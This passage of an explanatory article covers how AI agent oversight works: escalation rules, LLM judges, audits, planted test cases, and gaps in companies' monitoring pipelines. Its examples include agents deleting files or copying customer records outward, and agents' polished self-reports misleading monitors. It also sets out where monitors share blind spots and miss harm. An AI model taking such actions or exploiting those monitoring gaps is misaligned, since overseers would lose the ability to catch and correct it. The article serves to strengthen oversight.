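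| | Agent deletes a colleague's test file | Agent copies customer records to an outside server |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Code editing | Database work |
| First monitor | 8, flags | 9, flags |
| Second monitor | 3, does not flag | 4, does not flag |
| Probability of harm | 1 in 196 | 1 in 80 |
| Loss from a miss | 60 reviews | 5,000 reviews |
| Expected loss | 0.3 reviews | 63 reviews |
| Decision | Leave for random audit | Escalate |

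If a third monitor of the same quality also cleared the copied records, the probability of harm would fall to about 1 in 390. The expected loss would still be equivalent to 13 reviews, so the case should be escalated even though two of the three monitors cleared the records.

Disputes about what the policy means should skip this queue and go straight to the person responsible for the policy, because more verdicts would not settle them.

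### Blind first reviews and tiered adjudication

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a production system at Meta that grades conversations between customers and businesses' AI agents. For each sampled conversation, an AI judge and a person give separate verdicts, and the person can't see the judge's. The verdict stands if they agree; otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both verdicts and the judge's reasoning and decides. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a small group of experts can overrule them.

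The table shows how well each arrangement identified whether an agent had completed the customer's task:

| | Judge alone | Person alone | Judge and person, with escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, accuracy | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| First agent, completed tasks identified | 53.8% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Second agent, accuracy | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Second agent, completed tasks identified | 68.6% | 51.4% | 71.4% |

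The combined arrangement did best for both agents, but Luo and Gao reported no confidence intervals and ran no controlled comparison. They also didn't isolate the effect of blind first reviews, so the best evidence for such reviews still comes from breast screening.

The system treats a disagreement as a possible sign of a fault in the instructions as well as in a rater. Depending on what the reviewer finds, the team corrects the label, rewrites the guidelines or improves the judge.

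### Escalating when a judge is unsure

A disagreement alarm needs at least two verdicts on every case. An alternative that uses fewer verdicts is to start with one judge and add a second verdict only when the first judge's confidence is low. However, cases where the first judge is confident but wrong then never get a second verdict.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adds a statistical guarantee to this design. A team chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with the majority of human annotators, and collects a few hundred cases with human labels. It starts with a very strict confidence threshold, measures how often the judge disagrees with the human majority on the cases that pass, and calculates a cautious upper estimate of the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step, recalculating the estimate each time, and stops before the estimate exceeds 15%.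 With the settings in the paper, the chosen threshold meets the target with at least 90% probability.

The researchers measured confidence by prompting a judge up to five times with different examples of human choices and averaging the probabilities it gave to each answer. Cases that a small model was unsure about went to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. On comparisons of chatbot answers, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the three-model system accepted 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4 with its confidence threshold set to 85% met the target in only 0.1% of trials.

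The guarantee covers average agreement with people on the cases the system accepts. It does not show that people are right, or that any particular verdict is correct. It also holds only if the labelled cases resemble the new ones. In a test with answers from models absent from the labelled set, the system still met its targets more than 90% of the time, but a new kind of task could be a harder test.

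Average agreement is the wrong target when harm is rare. A judge that called all 100,000 transcripts in the running example safe would agree with perfect reviewers 99.9% of the time and miss all 100 harmful ones. A team could instead apply the same statistics to harmful transcripts alone. If a judge flags or escalates all of 45 harmful transcripts, the team can be 90% confident that the judge would clear at most 5% of similar ones, but a random sample would need about 45,000 transcripts to contain 45 harmful ones.

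More recent models can also work well in this design. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial judge called JEV, which returns a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation, and costs 0.36% as much as GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, JEV's verdict stood if its confidence was at least 0.9, and GPT-6 decided the remaining 31.5%. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much.

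The researchers then tried two new sets of tasks on which JEV was much weaker. They used 100 labelled pairs from each to choose stricter thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% but escalated 74% of pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

Li and colleagues chose the cheapest threshold that kept accuracy within two percentage points of GPT-6's. They note that a team that knows the cost of mistakes could calculate the threshold instead. If a judge's confidence is accurate and the next reviewer is always right, the cost rule gives:

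escalate if confidence < 1 − (cost of escalation / loss from a wrong verdict)

A threshold of 0.9 is right if a wrong verdict costs ten escalations. If it costs 123, the threshold should be 0.992.

In oversight, missing harm is usually far worse than raising a false flag, so the probability of harm is a better guide to escalation than the monitor's confidence. If a monitor gives a transcript a 5% probability of harm, it is 95% confident that the transcript is safe, and a confidence threshold of 0.9 would accept that verdict. But that transcript is about six times as likely to be harmful as one with a split verdict in the running example.

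Escalation also can't correct mistakes that both judges make. On 350 difficult pairs, JEV made 75 errors, and GPT-6 made 15 of those same errors. JEV was also confidently wrong more often when the worse answer was more elaborately written. At confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, it was wrong on 26 of 151 such pairs, compared with 7 of 136 when the two answers had similar styles. An agent's polished account of its own work might mislead a monitor in the same way.

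### Why checking only splits biases later estimates

Reviewers who read only disputed cases miss the mistakes that all the raters share. If a team then treats every agreed verdict as correct, its raters will look more accurate than they are.

This problem affects *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, whose adjudicators checked only cases where two models and the original label did not all agree. In one of its datasets, all three agreed on 194 of 235 news summaries, and the researchers kept those labels as the truth. After two people relabelled the other 41, GPT-5 Mini's measured accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 87.7% to 96.2%.

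Some of this improvement may be real, because the original labels contained mistakes. But both models were automatically counted as correct on all 194 unchecked summaries. If ten of those labels were wrong, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy would fall back to 86.0%. The adjudicators also saw the models' reasons before deciding, which may have drawn them towards the models' verdicts.

The same bias would distort an overseer's estimate of the monitors' sensitivity, which is really 80%:

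| Cases that people check | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if both monitors miss the same 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Only splits | 88% | 100% |
| Splits and double flags | 83% | 100% |
| All transcripts | 80% | 80% |

Checking the cases that both monitors flagged removes shared false alarms from the estimate, but the estimate still omits harm that neither monitor flagged. If the overseer uses the same labels to choose cut-offs, calculate the probability of harm or train a new monitor, those results will have the same error. For example, a new monitor would be trained to treat the missed incidents as harmless.

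### Random audits and planted cases

The remedy is to have people check a random sample of all cases, including those on which the monitors agree. These audits work well for common failures. Luo and Gao report audits of Meta's judges on live conversations. By the first audit, the judges had been in use for more than a year and their separate checks looked acceptable, but the audit showed they were no better than chance at detecting failures the agent could have avoided (Youden's J of −0.02). By the last reported audit, J had risen to 0.55.

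Auditors have to remain independent, though. Later in the same project, the human reviewers' labels began to match the audit labels every time. Luo and Gao concluded that they could no longer measure the reviewers' accuracy, not that it had become perfect.

Random audits are much less effective when harm is rare. If only one in 24,000 of the transcripts that neither monitor flagged is harmful, an audit of 1,000 of them has a 4% chance of finding any harm. If it finds none, the overseer can say with 95% confidence only that the monitors missed no more than about 290 harmful transcripts, even though the whole set contains just 100 harmful transcripts.

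An overseer can improve these odds by auditing a larger share of the transcripts with high scores. Suppose two of the four missed incidents are among the 5,000 cleared transcripts with the highest scores. Auditing a random 1,000 of those would find 0.4 incidents on average, about ten times as many as a random audit of the same size across all cleared transcripts. To keep the overall estimate unbiased, the overseer should count each incident found in that group as five, because the auditor read only a fifth of it. The overseer also needs to keep sampling low-scoring transcripts, or the audit would never find harm that both monitors score as 1.

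Planted cases give a more precise measure of shared misses. Pistillo and colleagues propose placing deliberate flaws among agents' work and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the people behind them. US airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. If an overseer planted 200 harmful transcripts and two monitors each missed about 40, they would both miss about eight of the same transcripts if their errors were independent and about 40 if their blind spots were identical, a difference too large to be chance.

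Planted cases test only for the kinds of harm that the testers thought of. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how much real harm oversight would catch.

### The path from a flag to a human decision

A good escalation rule is only one part of a monitoring system. Suppose monitors read 90% of agents' activity and flag 80% of the attacks in it. Automated filters then keep half of the flagged attacks, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks that reach them. The whole system catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 29%, of attacks. A company that published only the monitors' 80% would greatly overstate how many attacks its system catches.

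GovAI concluded in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had not published enough for outsiders to judge the overall effectiveness of their offline monitoring. Offline monitors read transcripts after the agents have acted. Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic reported how often monitors flagged these attacks, but not how often they passed later filters and reached a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

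GovAI asks companies to publish four figures:

- the share of AI outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those attacks that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends making synthetic attacks similar to real ones, since the second and third figures are otherwise uninformative.

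Some of the gaps have narrowed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The company also reports that reviews almost always happen within a week. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody had published a test of the human reviewers by November 2026. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

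An escalation rule can't help with transcripts that nobody searches. When Anthropic investigated incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, its first search left out a set of transcripts in which the models had internet access. The company found them while gathering material for the independent evaluator METR, and they contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

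Outside assessors could check some of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests giving them access to escalation queues and records of how reviewers handled past flags. Such checks can be expensive. METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries from an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. Their visit grew from two planned days to six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. Findings can also go out of date quickly, because companies keep changing their monitoring systems.
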